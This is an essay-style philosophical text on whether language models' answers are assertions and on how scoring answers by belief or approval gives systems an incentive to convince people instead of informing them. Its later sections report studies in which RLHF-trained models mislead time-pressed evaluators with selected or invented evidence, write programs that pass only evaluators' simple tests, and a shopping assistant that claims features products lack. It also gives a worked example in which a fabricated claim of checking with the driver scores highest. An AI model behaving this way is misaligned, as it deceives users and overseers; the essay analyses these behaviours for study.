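Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, gave this test to three groups of children. Of 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did, although the autistic group had a higher average verbal level than the group with Down's syndrome. Poor language alone therefore doesn't seem to explain their wrong answers.

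Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin (2003) used research on autism against Grice in *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers*. They argued that some autistic people are competent speakers but have a severely limited understanding of what it is to have a belief. If meaning something required thoughts about other people's thoughts, these people couldn't mean anything by what they say, which is very hard to accept. A few clear cases would be enough to refute the claim that every speaker has Grice's intentions, so the argument doesn't require all autistic people to have this difficulty. Many may not, as the four children who passed show.

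It is harder to be sure that these are clear cases, because someone may understand belief but find a spoken test too demanding, as Harris replied in the case of young children. The evidence therefore counts against Grice's account without refuting it.

Function accounts are safer here because they require speakers and hearers only to have beliefs, not to think about beliefs. A three-year-old who doesn't understand that people can have false beliefs can still give her grandmother a true one by saying "Daddy's in the garden."

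### Simpler communicative intentions

Richard Moore replies that communicative intentions can be simpler than Grice's formula suggests. In *Gricean communication and cognitive development* (2017), he argues that someone can communicate in a minimally Gricean way without a concept of belief and without such layered thoughts. Roughly, the speaker has to produce a sign to get a response and address it to someone, for example by making eye contact. An infant who wants her mother to pass a cup might catch her mother's eye and point at the cup. The eye contact shows that the pointing is meant for her mother, but the infant doesn't have to think about her mother recognizing her intentions.

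This reply works well for requests, because the infant wants her mother to do something. It is less clear how it works for telling. If telling someone something means intending her to believe it, a speaker with no concept of belief seems unable to intend that. Perhaps the three-year-old only wants her grandmother to look in the garden, or to know where Daddy is in a sense that doesn't require the child to understand false belief. If so, Moore's reply may show that young children have communicative intentions, but not that they intend to produce belief.

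Speakers with simple intentions could also sustain a practice whose function is to produce belief. The philosopher Pierre Jacob thinks that Millikan's approach powerfully explains why linguistic signs persist, but that it needs an account of their users' psychology. Millikan rejects the Gricean account of that psychology, but one could still accept both her explanation of why statements persist and Moore's account of what a child does in making one. The practice would then have the function of producing belief, even though the child, and perhaps everyone else taking part, aimed only to get a response.

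### Whether a single device inherits the function

If railways keep putting up departure boards partly because passengers believe them, a particular board may have the function of giving passengers true beliefs, even if nobody reads it today. It may also keep that function if it is faulty. Millikan points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a device can be unable to perform its function because something went wrong in its production.

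A new kind of display can have a function too. Millikan's example is a chameleon whose skin changes to match its surroundings. Even if no chameleon has had a particular pattern before, the pattern has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the mechanism producing it is for. Likewise, if the railway introduces a train at 23:47, the board's first "23:47" has the function of informing passengers about it.

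A copy inherits the function of producing belief only if the original's effect on belief helps to explain why the copy exists or stays in use. A theatre might build an exact replica of the departure board as scenery. Even if the railway's boards exist because they inform passengers, the replica exists because it looks right from the audience's seats. Similarly, a parrot at the station might pick up "23:40" from the clerk and keep saying it because the staff find it funny and give it biscuits, even though the clerk's words may have persisted because they informed people.

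A system's function may also come from its designers' intentions. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give an account of when AI systems are trustworthy, on which a system's obligations depend on its functions. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, explains that these functions may come from the system's history or from its designers. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks the account works well for systems that diagnose cancer, which acquire the function of representing something, but doubts that it extends straightforwardly to systems with other kinds of function.

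Representing something correctly is different from getting someone to believe it. A diagnostic system could classify every scan correctly even if no doctor ever read the results. If a hospital keeps the system because its classifications match later biopsies, that history gives it the function of being accurate. But if the hospital keeps it because doctors find its reports convincing, it may acquire the function of being believed, whether or not the reports are true.

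## Whether a language model's answers are assertions

The argument that applies Grice's analysis to answering systems assumes that anything that answers a question is asserting or telling something. If the language model's answer "23:40" is neither an assertion nor a telling, the argument fails for language models, whether or not telling requires an intention to produce belief.

### Whether the words mean anything

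Some philosophers deny even that the model's reply means that the last train leaves at 23:40. As Mallory explains in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), they reason that, on theories in Grice's tradition, words have meaning because speakers use them with communicative intentions. Chatbots have no such intentions, on this reasoning, so their output is meaningless. Theories based on convention can lead to the same conclusion. On one version, following a convention requires being able to do otherwise, and a chatbot can only do what its program makes it do.

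Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject this conclusion. They hold that if someone asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and it replies "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the reply is a true, ordinary English sentence. They leave open whether Claude itself means anything by it. In their view, a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without any mind or intention behind it, and even people sometimes say something other than what they intended to say, as when a clerk says "23:40" instead of "22:40" by mistake.

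They also point out that our complaints about chatbots depend on what the chatbots' words mean. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it had read every word of them, and it quoted lines she hadn't written. We can call these replies false only if the words have their usual meaning.

Mallory could answer that the replies are false only in a game of make-believe, in which we imagine somebody speaking. A follower of Grice could answer more simply that if words get their general meaning from the intentions people usually have in using them, a chatbot's sentence can inherit that meaning from human speakers. He or she could then accept what Stone and Stojnić say about the sentence without accepting that the chatbot means anything by it.

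Words can be meaningful without being asserted, as in the clause "if the last train leaves at 23:40". People can even use words that nobody meant to produce. Mallory mentions Herman Cappelen's example of using an accidental ink stain, shaped like writing, to ask for a quarter. Likewise, if the traveller forwards the model's "23:40" to her sister, she tells her sister the time, whether or not anyone told the traveller.

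### Why the answers look like assertions

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think we should take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. People keep using chatbots partly because their replies are often informative, so the replies may have the function of informing. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words at different times. People complain if a model invents a railway in reply to a traveller, but not if it invents one for a short story. Unlike a clock, a chatbot can also give reasons for its answer, avoid contradicting it in the next line, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

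The question also arises for simpler machines. The philosophers Freiman and Miller, in a passage quoted in Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), imagine an employee making an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. They ask why it isn't also an assertion when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. The message has the same function, passengers learn from it for the same reason, and the experience of hearing it is the same.

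According to Williams and Bayne, Freiman and Miller call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to resemble testimony and it conforms to a standard similar to the one for human testimony. This definition covers the dates that cameras print on photographs as well as chatbots' answers, so it doesn't capture what is special about chatbots.

The comparison is a good objection to the view that an announcement must come from somebody who wants passengers to believe it, because the bored station announcer doesn't care whether they do. But passengers can blame the announcer if he announces a train he can see has already gone, whereas if the computer announces it, they can only blame whoever runs the computer.

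### Whether anyone can hold the model to its answer

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make this difference part of their account. They argue that something can assert only if it meets two requirements:

1. It produces outputs with a descriptive function, such as being true or informative.
2. The agents it deals with can sanction it.

A model that has only learned to predict the next piece of text fails the first requirement. Its function is at most to continue a text in a likely way, so it might complete "The last train leaves at" with a common departure time from some other town. If developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, to give correct answers or keep to its sources, it may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second.

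According to Williams and Bayne, the second requirement has three parts. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. We can keep track of how often a model is right. Some models may also be sensitive to our judgements, because developers use people's ratings of answers to train them. But a model seems to have no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors. We wouldn't say that anyone had punished the thermometer or that its readings were assertions.

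The thermometer example shows that correcting something isn't the same as sanctioning it, but not that every speaker must have something to lose. A stranger who is changing trains and will never return loses nothing if the traveller stops trusting him, but he can still tell her the wrong time. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that people can sanction him in general, even if this traveller can't. The requirement then seems to describe who can take part in the practice of asserting, rather than what makes each assertion an assertion.

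### Almotahari's argument from respect

Almotahari also denies that present-day models can assert, but he uses "assertion" in a narrower sense than usual. For him, it is a kind of speech that passes on knowledge in an especially direct way, as part of a joint inquiry. When such speech succeeds, he thinks, the speaker has what he calls discursive respect for the hearer. This is a disposition to give the hearer's goal in the conversation its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. The clerk has it if the traveller's need to catch her train guides his answer. Almotahari argues as follows:

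1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have it.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of assertion do.
5. Only something that can speak cooperatively can pass on knowledge in that way.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

The first premise relies on Grice's later account of conversation, which holds that rational speakers contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires. Almotahari imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help. When she starts to explain, he interrupts to say that he was only curious, and wishes her luck. His reply is rude, and it also suggests that he doesn't understand how conversation works.

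Almotahari supports the second premise by asking what we would owe a model that had discursive respect for us. When people depend on each other in a joint project, anyone who accepts another's respect without returning it takes advantage of that person. So if the model respected the traveller, she would have to respect it in return. If she walked away from the clerk in the middle of his sentence, she would owe him an apology or an explanation. But she owes the model nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that the model never had discursive respect for her.

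But even if the model gave her goal exactly the right weight in composing its answer, perhaps she owes it nothing, because it has no interests she could harm. Almotahari replies that a disposition to give her goal that weight wouldn't then play the role of discursive respect, because part of that role is to place the other person under an obligation. This reply makes his fifth premise harder to accept. The traveller learns the time from the clerk because his answer is right and suits her purpose, and it isn't clear how her duty not to walk off helps her learn it.

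Almotahari allows that a reliable model could pass on knowledge without respect, but he thinks it would do so in a different way, perhaps as macaques do with their calls. He also holds that very young children don't assert things in his sense, though he accepts that they do in the everyday sense. His argument therefore leaves open whether models also assert things in the everyday sense. An answer that met his standard would still aim at the hearer's belief, because he describes asserting something as inviting the hearer to believe it.

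### Make-believe and half-formed assertions

Mallory thinks that we treat chatbots as characters in a game of make-believe. A chatbot's text is a prop that leads us to imagine someone speaking, as a doll leads a child to imagine a baby. This needn't involve any mistake. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that the secretary had watched him write the program and was probably no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

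We can learn about the world from such a game. Mallory says that when we use a pocket calculator, we go along with the idea that it answers our questions, although it only produces marks. We learn the right sum because the marks reliably match the results of correct arithmetic. Similarly, the traveller can imagine that the model has told her "23:40" and learn when her train leaves, if the way the model works makes its answers reliable. On this account, nobody intends her to believe the time, except in the make-believe.

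Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats a chatbot as no more than a very convincing calculator. A chatbot does seem to have more in common with human speakers than a calculator does, since it can explain and withdraw its answers. Mallory also admits that some people think they are talking to someone, such as a person who argues with a bot on social media without realising what it is, and these people aren't playing a game.

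Williams and Bayne propose instead that chatbots make proto-assertions. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she may only partly understand her words, other people's minds and the rules of conversation. Williams and Bayne think she is on the way to asserting, much as a child who takes a few hesitant steps is on the way to walking.

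Williams and Bayne think chatbots also have some of the relevant abilities, in a different combination. Marks and Tegmark found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that corresponded to whether a statement was true. Altering these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne take this as evidence of states that are somewhat like beliefs. A thermometer that recalibrates itself has no such states and can't explain its readings, so they don't have to count it as a proto-asserter.

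Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees. Someone has either made a bet or not, and they think asserting is the same. But even if each bet is all or nothing, the abilities needed for betting can develop gradually, so there may be no exact point at which a child becomes able to bet. Williams and Bayne need no more than this to defend their idea of proto-assertion. However, proto-assertion doesn't restore the argument about answering systems. They suggest that it may require only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs to know, and a speaker could have that without intending anyone to believe anything.

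### Speaking through a system

Perhaps someone else makes the assertion through the model. Williams and Bayne describe Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Philosophers call this proxy speech and call the person whose speech it is the principal. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses every fine it issues.

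This works well if the railway installs a language model on its website and promises to stand behind the answers. The railway then tells the traveller the time, even if none of its staff has thought about her train. It can also intend her to believe the answer. It intends passengers to believe whatever its printed timetable contains, although it knows there may be misprints, and it can have the same general intention about its model's answers. The railway, not the model, may well satisfy Grice's first clause.

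A general-purpose chatbot's principal is harder to find. The company that developed it hasn't checked its answers about trains and may warn users not to rely on them. But a company can refuse to vouch for an answer and still want people to believe it. The company would then intend to produce belief without making the commitment that normally comes with telling someone something.

Butlin and Viebahn raise another difficulty, which Williams and Bayne report. Someone who reads out a script on another person's behalf only conveys that person's assertion. A spokesman who may choose his own words seems to make his own assertions about what the minister thinks. If the model is like the script reader, the proxy account leaves out how much of the answer the model composes. If it is like the spokesman, its defenders have to show that the model can assert after all. One could reply that the railway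 may adopt words it didn't compose, as someone adopts the verse in a birthday card by signing it. But someone who signs a card has usually read the verse, while the railway endorses the model's answers before they exist.

### Commitments with nobody to keep them

If neither the model nor a principal is responsible for the answer "23:40", the traveller has nobody to complain to. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. Philosophers already speak of responsibility gaps when a self-driving car kills someone and nobody could have foreseen or prevented it. Löhr thinks the gap is clearer with speech, because an assertion creates a commitment to a particular person. In his example, a digital assistant tells its user that a film starts at eight, and the user later complains that it didn't. The assistant apologises and promises to be more careful,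 but it doesn't seem able to owe anyone an apology or keep a promise.

Löhr thinks we could either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. He prefers the first option, because otherwise we would have no language for describing what chatbots do and how we should deal with them. But Mallory's account seems to provide such a language. We can say that the assistant promised to be more careful and mean only that it did so in the make-believe, just as we say that Hamlet promised to avenge his father.

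Löhr allows that a new law could fill a responsibility gap. Such a law might make the company pay whenever its chatbot gave someone the wrong train time. The traveller would then get compensation, but the company wouldn't have asserted the time, just as an insurer who agrees to pay for her hotel makes no claim about the train.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. This seems too strong. If the traveller had checked the model's answers against the timetable a hundred times and found them all correct, she would have some reason to believe the next one, even if nobody vouched for it. But she would have no one who owed her an explanation if it was wrong.

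### Moore's paradox in language models

These arguments concern what models are, but researchers can also test how models handle sentences that are odd only as assertions, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Philosophers call this oddity Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it to test twelve models, with and without letting them reason in writing before answering. Eleven were from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5.

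The models read statements that a speaker called Robin had made sincerely, and judged whether what she said made sense. The statements covered 200 subjects, each with three endings. For example, "The side gate is closed" could continue with "but that's okay", the contradiction "but it isn't", or the Moorean "but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted the first ending most often, then the Moorean one, and the contradiction least often, as people do in the same task.

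The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin was a pupil reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment. Acceptance of "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence. The models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it out, and not only to its wording.

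Zheng and colleagues also tested which norm of assertion the models applied to Robin. They compared the belief rule with the justification rule, treating her evidence as her justification. The table shows how the two rules apply to the Moorean sentence in four of the study's situations.

| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence true? | Belief rule | Justification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has checked it and believes it is closed. | No | Forbids it | Forbids it |
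| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no opinion. | Yes | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| The gate is closed and looked closed to her, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. | Yes | Forbids it | Allows it |
| The gate is open, as she believes, but she is reading out notes that say it is closed. | No | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

In twelve such situations, each model rated how likely Robin was to say that the gate was closed, that it wasn't, or that she didn't know, and how likely she was to say the Moorean sentence. The ratings of the Qwen and Gemma models and of Haiku agreed best with the belief rule. When the K2 models used reasoning, their ratings agreed equally well with both rules. In the third situation, Haiku gave an average of 61% of its rating to Robin saying that the gate wasn't closed, against her own evidence, and 7% to the Moorean sentence.

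These ratings are weak evidence that the models accept a belief rule, because the question was what Robin was likely to say, not what she was allowed to say. People usually say what they believe, so a model that was good at predicting what they say would give similar ratings even if assertion had no rule.

The researchers also reversed the task. They gave the models Robin's words and asked how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow this formula, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

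P(situation | words) ∝ P(situation) × P(words | situation)

If Robin would never say the words in a given situation, the last term is zero and the listener should rule that situation out, but the models often didn't. Most of them predicted that Robin wouldn't utter the Moorean sentence when a feeling made her doubt the evidence, but then treated that situation as a plausible explanation of why she had uttered it. Across the four families, the share of situations that the models wrongly kept open in this way ranged from 27% to 58% with reasoning and from 2% to 34% without it.

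The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. When they saw the Moorean sentence without context, they rejected it in 70% of their chains of reasoning by naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. In none did they work out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, though they warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its judgement.

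In all these tests the models judged Robin's words and made no claims of their own about gates. The results show that the models distinguish asserting from reading aloud, but not that they assert anything or intend anyone to believe their answers. Similarly, someone can know from a book which chess moves are illegal without ever having played. Even a model that never produced a Moorean sentence in its own answers would only be behaving like a speaker who says what she believes, and such a speaker needn't want to convince anyone.

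### Whether the worry depends on assertion

Denying that models assert blocks the argument from Grice, but a system might still choose its answers by how likely people are to believe them. Almotahari and Mallory both accept that people learn things from chatbots. The traveller who reads "23:40" on her screen will walk to the station at half past eleven whether or not the model's answer counts as an assertion.

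People can also influence beliefs without asserting anything, as the clerk did by planting the old timetable. The traveller does know where a model's answer came from, but she may misjudge what supports it. The answer reads as if it came from someone who would be embarrassed to be wrong, so she may trust it for reasons that apply only to the clerk.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, denying that a model's answers are assertions gives us an extra reason to worry. Clerks are careful partly because they suffer when travellers stop trusting them. A model doesn't suffer, so the pressure has to fall on the company that runs it, which can lose customers. But customers leave only over mistakes they notice. If the model wrongly tells the traveller that the last train has gone, she may take a hotel room and never learn of the mistake.

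## Where the asker's belief enters an answering system's objective

Developers can select answers for the beliefs those answers produce, even if the answers aren't assertions and nothing in the system resembles an intention. The aim then lies in how the developers score answers. The score can depend on whether an answer is true, what the asker believes after reading it, or whether she approves of it. A good answer often scores well on all three, so we can tell these objectives apart only in cases where they favour different answers.

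### Scoring a speaker by what the listener believes

Cognitive scientists use the rational speech act model to predict what people will say and how others will interpret it. It gives a mathematical form to Grice's idea that hearers work out what speakers mean by assuming that they are cooperating. As Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain, the speaker in the model chooses an utterance by its utility:

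U(u; s) = log L(s | u) − C(u)

Here *s* is the true state of the world and *u* is an utterance. L(s | u) is the probability the listener assigns to *s* after hearing *u*, and C(u) is the cost of *u*, such as the effort of saying it. The utility rises as the listener becomes more confident of the truth and falls as C(u) increases.

In the basic version, the listener is an imaginary person who takes every utterance literally and believes it. Suppose she knows only that the last train leaves at 23:00, 23:20 or 23:40, and thinks these equally likely. If it leaves at 23:40, the answer "It leaves at 23:40" raises her probability for the true time to 1, while "It leaves after 23:00" raises it only to 1/2. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0 and −0.69, so the exact answer has the higher utility U if the model penalizes both answers equally. The speaker doesn't always choose the answer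 with the highest utility, but chooses each utterance with a probability proportional to exp(αU). A larger α makes the speaker choose the best one more reliably.

This speaker never says anything she knows to be false, because the literal listener gives zero probability to any state in which the utterance is false, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But this safeguard depends on what the score covers. Scontras and colleagues also describe a version for exaggeration, in which someone says his coffee cost "a million dollars" to convey that he resents the price. The state includes the price and his feelings, but the score covers only the listener's belief about his feelings, so a false statement about the price can have the highest utility. This exaggeration won't mislead anyone who knows what coffee costs, but a score that covers only one question can also favour falsehoods that do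 mislead people.

### Three answers about the last train

Suppose the last train leaves at 23:40, and a traveller asks a language model when it leaves. Unlike the literal listener, she has doubts about what she reads. The utility still applies to her because *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) states it for listeners in general. The table gives her confidence in the true time after each of three answers, which all take the same effort to produce.

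| Answer | Her confidence in 23:40 | Belief score (natural logarithm) | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It leaves at 23:40." | 0.6 | −0.51 | 1 |
| "There is a train after 23:00." | 0.4 | −0.92 | 1 |
| "I just checked with the driver, it leaves at 23:40." | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 |

The answer about the driver has the best belief score. It also leads the traveller to believe falsely that someone spoke to the driver, but this doesn't lower the score, which covers only the departure time. A system that followed the model would give this answer 47% of the time with α at 1 and 87% of the time with α at 5.

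The full model includes a listener who considers what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. Such a listener could stop being impressed once she noticed that the system always claimed to have checked, just as the traveller in the signalling game would learn to ignore a misleading lamp. But our traveller can reason this way only if she knows how the system chooses its answers. She will also find that the train leaves exactly when the system said, which gives her no reason to doubt the story about the driver.

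Suppose the developers instead give an answer 1 point if everything in it is true and 0 if anything in it is false. This rules out the answer about the driver but leaves the exact answer and the vague one tied. They could break the tie by how well each answer fits the question. The traveller asked when the last train leaves, so they could give credit only for an answer that states a time. Or they could break the tie by what she believes afterwards, since the exact answer leaves her more confident.

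Both methods favour "It leaves at 23:40" here, but they can disagree about longer answers. Suppose the system adds, truthfully, that forty thousand people use this line every day. This isn't evidence about the departure time, but it might make the traveller more confident. A developer who measured the traveller's confidence would then reward the addition, while one who checked only for a correct time would not. Still, using belief only to choose among true answers is much less dangerous than using it to choose among all answers.

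The model's measure of informativeness can be calculated without knowing a real hearer's beliefs. For a literal listener who thinks all the states equally likely, Scontras and colleagues separate truth from informativity, which is 1 divided by the number of states in which the utterance is true. With the three possible times, the informativity of "It leaves at 23:40" is 1 and that of "It leaves after 23:00" is 1/2. They derive this measure from the idea that speakers want to bring listeners' beliefs into line with their own, but a developer could calculate it from just the possible times and the meanings of the words.

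Zheng and colleagues make the same separation in their study of Moore's paradox, but they replace truth with a norm of assertion. Their speaker considers only the utterances that the norm permits and favours the more informative ones. This preference, unlike the norm alone, explains why the clerk says "23:40" and not "before midnight", and it doesn't require him to convince anyone.

### Accurate belief and strong belief

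Scoring the hearer's belief is also different from scoring how convincing an answer is. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 to 23:40 and 0.3 to 23:20. For uncertain speakers, Scontras and colleagues average the utility over the states that the speaker considers possible. If the traveller ends up with confidence *q* in 23:40 and 1 − *q* in 23:20, and we ignore costs, the average is:

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)

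The average is highest, at −0.61, when *q* is 0.7. It falls to −0.76 if the system makes her 90% sure. So a system with this objective scores worse if it makes her more confident than it is. If the developers scored only how sure she was, the score would keep rising with her confidence, whatever the evidence.

An objective that rewards accurate belief is therefore safer than one that rewards conviction, but it still does not limit how the system produces the belief. When the system knows that the train leaves at 23:40, the story about the driver still scores highest.

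### The asker as a source of information

A helpful answer takes account of what the asker has said and what she already knows. If the traveller writes in French, the system should answer in French. If she says she knows about the 23:20 and asks whether anything leaves later, the system needn't mention the 23:20. In both cases the system uses information about her to choose its answer, but its developers may still be scoring only whether the answer is true and fits her question.

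A system that aimed at her belief would use the same information and might give the same answers. So we can't tell just from a system's adapting to her whether it is trying to answer her question or to convince her. That depends on whether it chooses the answer for its effect on her belief.

### Whether the system would still choose the same answer

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for whether an agent intends to cause an outcome, building on earlier definitions by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, the agent intends the outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire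 if he were sure to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

We can ask whether the system would still choose the same answer if the traveller were going to believe the truth whatever it said. That depends on what the developers score.

- *Truth.* Even if the traveller is sure to believe that the train leaves at 23:40, the answer "23:10" scores 0 and "23:40" scores 1. The system still chooses "23:40", so her belief is a side effect. Similarly, the exam candidate answers "1815" although the examiner already knows the date.
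- *Belief.* If her confidence is sure to be 0.9 whatever the system says, every answer has a belief score of −0.11. The story about the driver no longer has an advantage, so the system had chosen it for its effect on her belief.
- *Approval.* If she gives higher ratings to answers that make her surer, fixing her confidence removes the advantage of the story about the driver. Her belief is then a means to a good rating. Ward and colleagues count such means as intended, just as a robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans.

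People usually approve of an answer for several reasons, such as its politeness and confidence. Fixing the traveller's belief might then not be enough to make another answer equally good. Ward and colleagues allow for this. In their example, a woman gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. She intends all three because together they explain why she gives. Similarly, a system could intend to convince the traveller even if it also needed to be polite to get a high rating.

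We also have to identify which belief the system aims at. Suppose a system doesn't know when the train leaves but says "23:40" because travellers rate definite answers higher than "I don't know". If a traveller rates the answer at once and is sure to see the right time on the departure board later, the definite answer still gets the higher rating, so the system didn't choose it to give her a true belief about the train. But if she were sure to feel well informed whatever the system said, the definite answer might lose its advantage. In that case, the system aims at her belief that she has received a good answer.

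The test doesn't show that a system has the mental states Grice had in mind. It treats the system as an agent that chooses actions using some model of their effects, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far this is true of language models. A system also doesn't always pursue the objective its developers train it on. Ward and colleagues describe a program trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept going right. A language model trained to give true answers could similarly learn to pursue something else that had usually led to a good score.

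Ward and colleagues also tried a version of the test that relies only on behaviour, using GPT-4, a 2023 model. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hints when the user's first message already contained the word, but still hinted when the message mentioned an apple instead. Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach him. Perhaps naming the explosive made the model treat the request as dangerous. Likewise, if a model's answer changes when we tell it that the traveller already knows the time, the extra sentence may have affected the answer in some other way.

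### Following the route from answer to score

Developers often know how they score a system even if they don't know what it intends. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses objectives with causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show what affects what. It distinguishes the value of having information about something from the incentive to control it. The system can use the traveller's question and her earlier beliefs but can't change them, because they come before its answer. It may be able to raise its score by influencing what she believes afterwards.

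On their analysis, this incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the answer to the asker's belief and from that belief to the score. Ward and colleagues prove that intention, as they define it, requires the same kind of path.

| What the developers score | Route from answer to score | Possible incentive to influence her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Answer → comparison with the timetable → score | No |
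| Belief | Answer → her belief → score | Yes |
| Approval | Answer → her belief → her rating → score | Yes |

The answer may well change the traveller's belief under the truth objective too, but the change doesn't affect the score. The diagrams show only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. Their accuracy also depends on how well we know the arrows. If the person who checks answers against the timetable accepts confident ones when in doubt, the checker's belief lies on a path that the developers left out of the diagram.

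Everitt and colleagues show how a different scoring rule can remove a system's incentive to change its users' opinions. A system that recommends posts and is scored by clicks may gain by changing users' opinions, for example if emotional users are easier to predict. They suggest scoring it instead by the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer improve the score.

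Developers could try the same thing with answers by scoring a prediction of the traveller's belief instead of her actual belief. Her actual belief would then no longer affect the score. But if the prediction is accurate, the story about the driver will still score best, since the model will predict a confidence of 0.9, and the system will still give the answer most likely to convince her. The recommender's designers wanted users to click on things they liked, and wanted only to stop the system from changing their tastes. With answers, the effect we are worried about is the one the model predicts.

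### What training on approval has done

Developers commonly train language models in a similar way, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings, and nobody has to read the answers during this step.

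Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training made answers more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table compares the models before and after training. The first two rows both come from the reading task, but their reward models were trained on different human judgements.

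| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General preferences between chatbots' replies | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple tests of each program | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward in the first row, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. This comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the increase didn't come from more correct answers. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

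In the programming experiment, the reward contained no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest ones. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs. So an objective can favour convincing answers without referring to anyone's belief, as long as it copies the way people decide what to believe.

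The evaluators in the reading task had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). With more time, they would probably have caught more mistakes. The results therefore apply best to people who can't check an answer properly and who often ask for that reason.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant, a version of Llama-3-8b trained for immediate user satisfaction. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

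| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model represented as true, using the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between these representations and the model's claims, and had not made the model much more confused about the products. If they are right, making the model better informed wouldn't be enough to make it honest.

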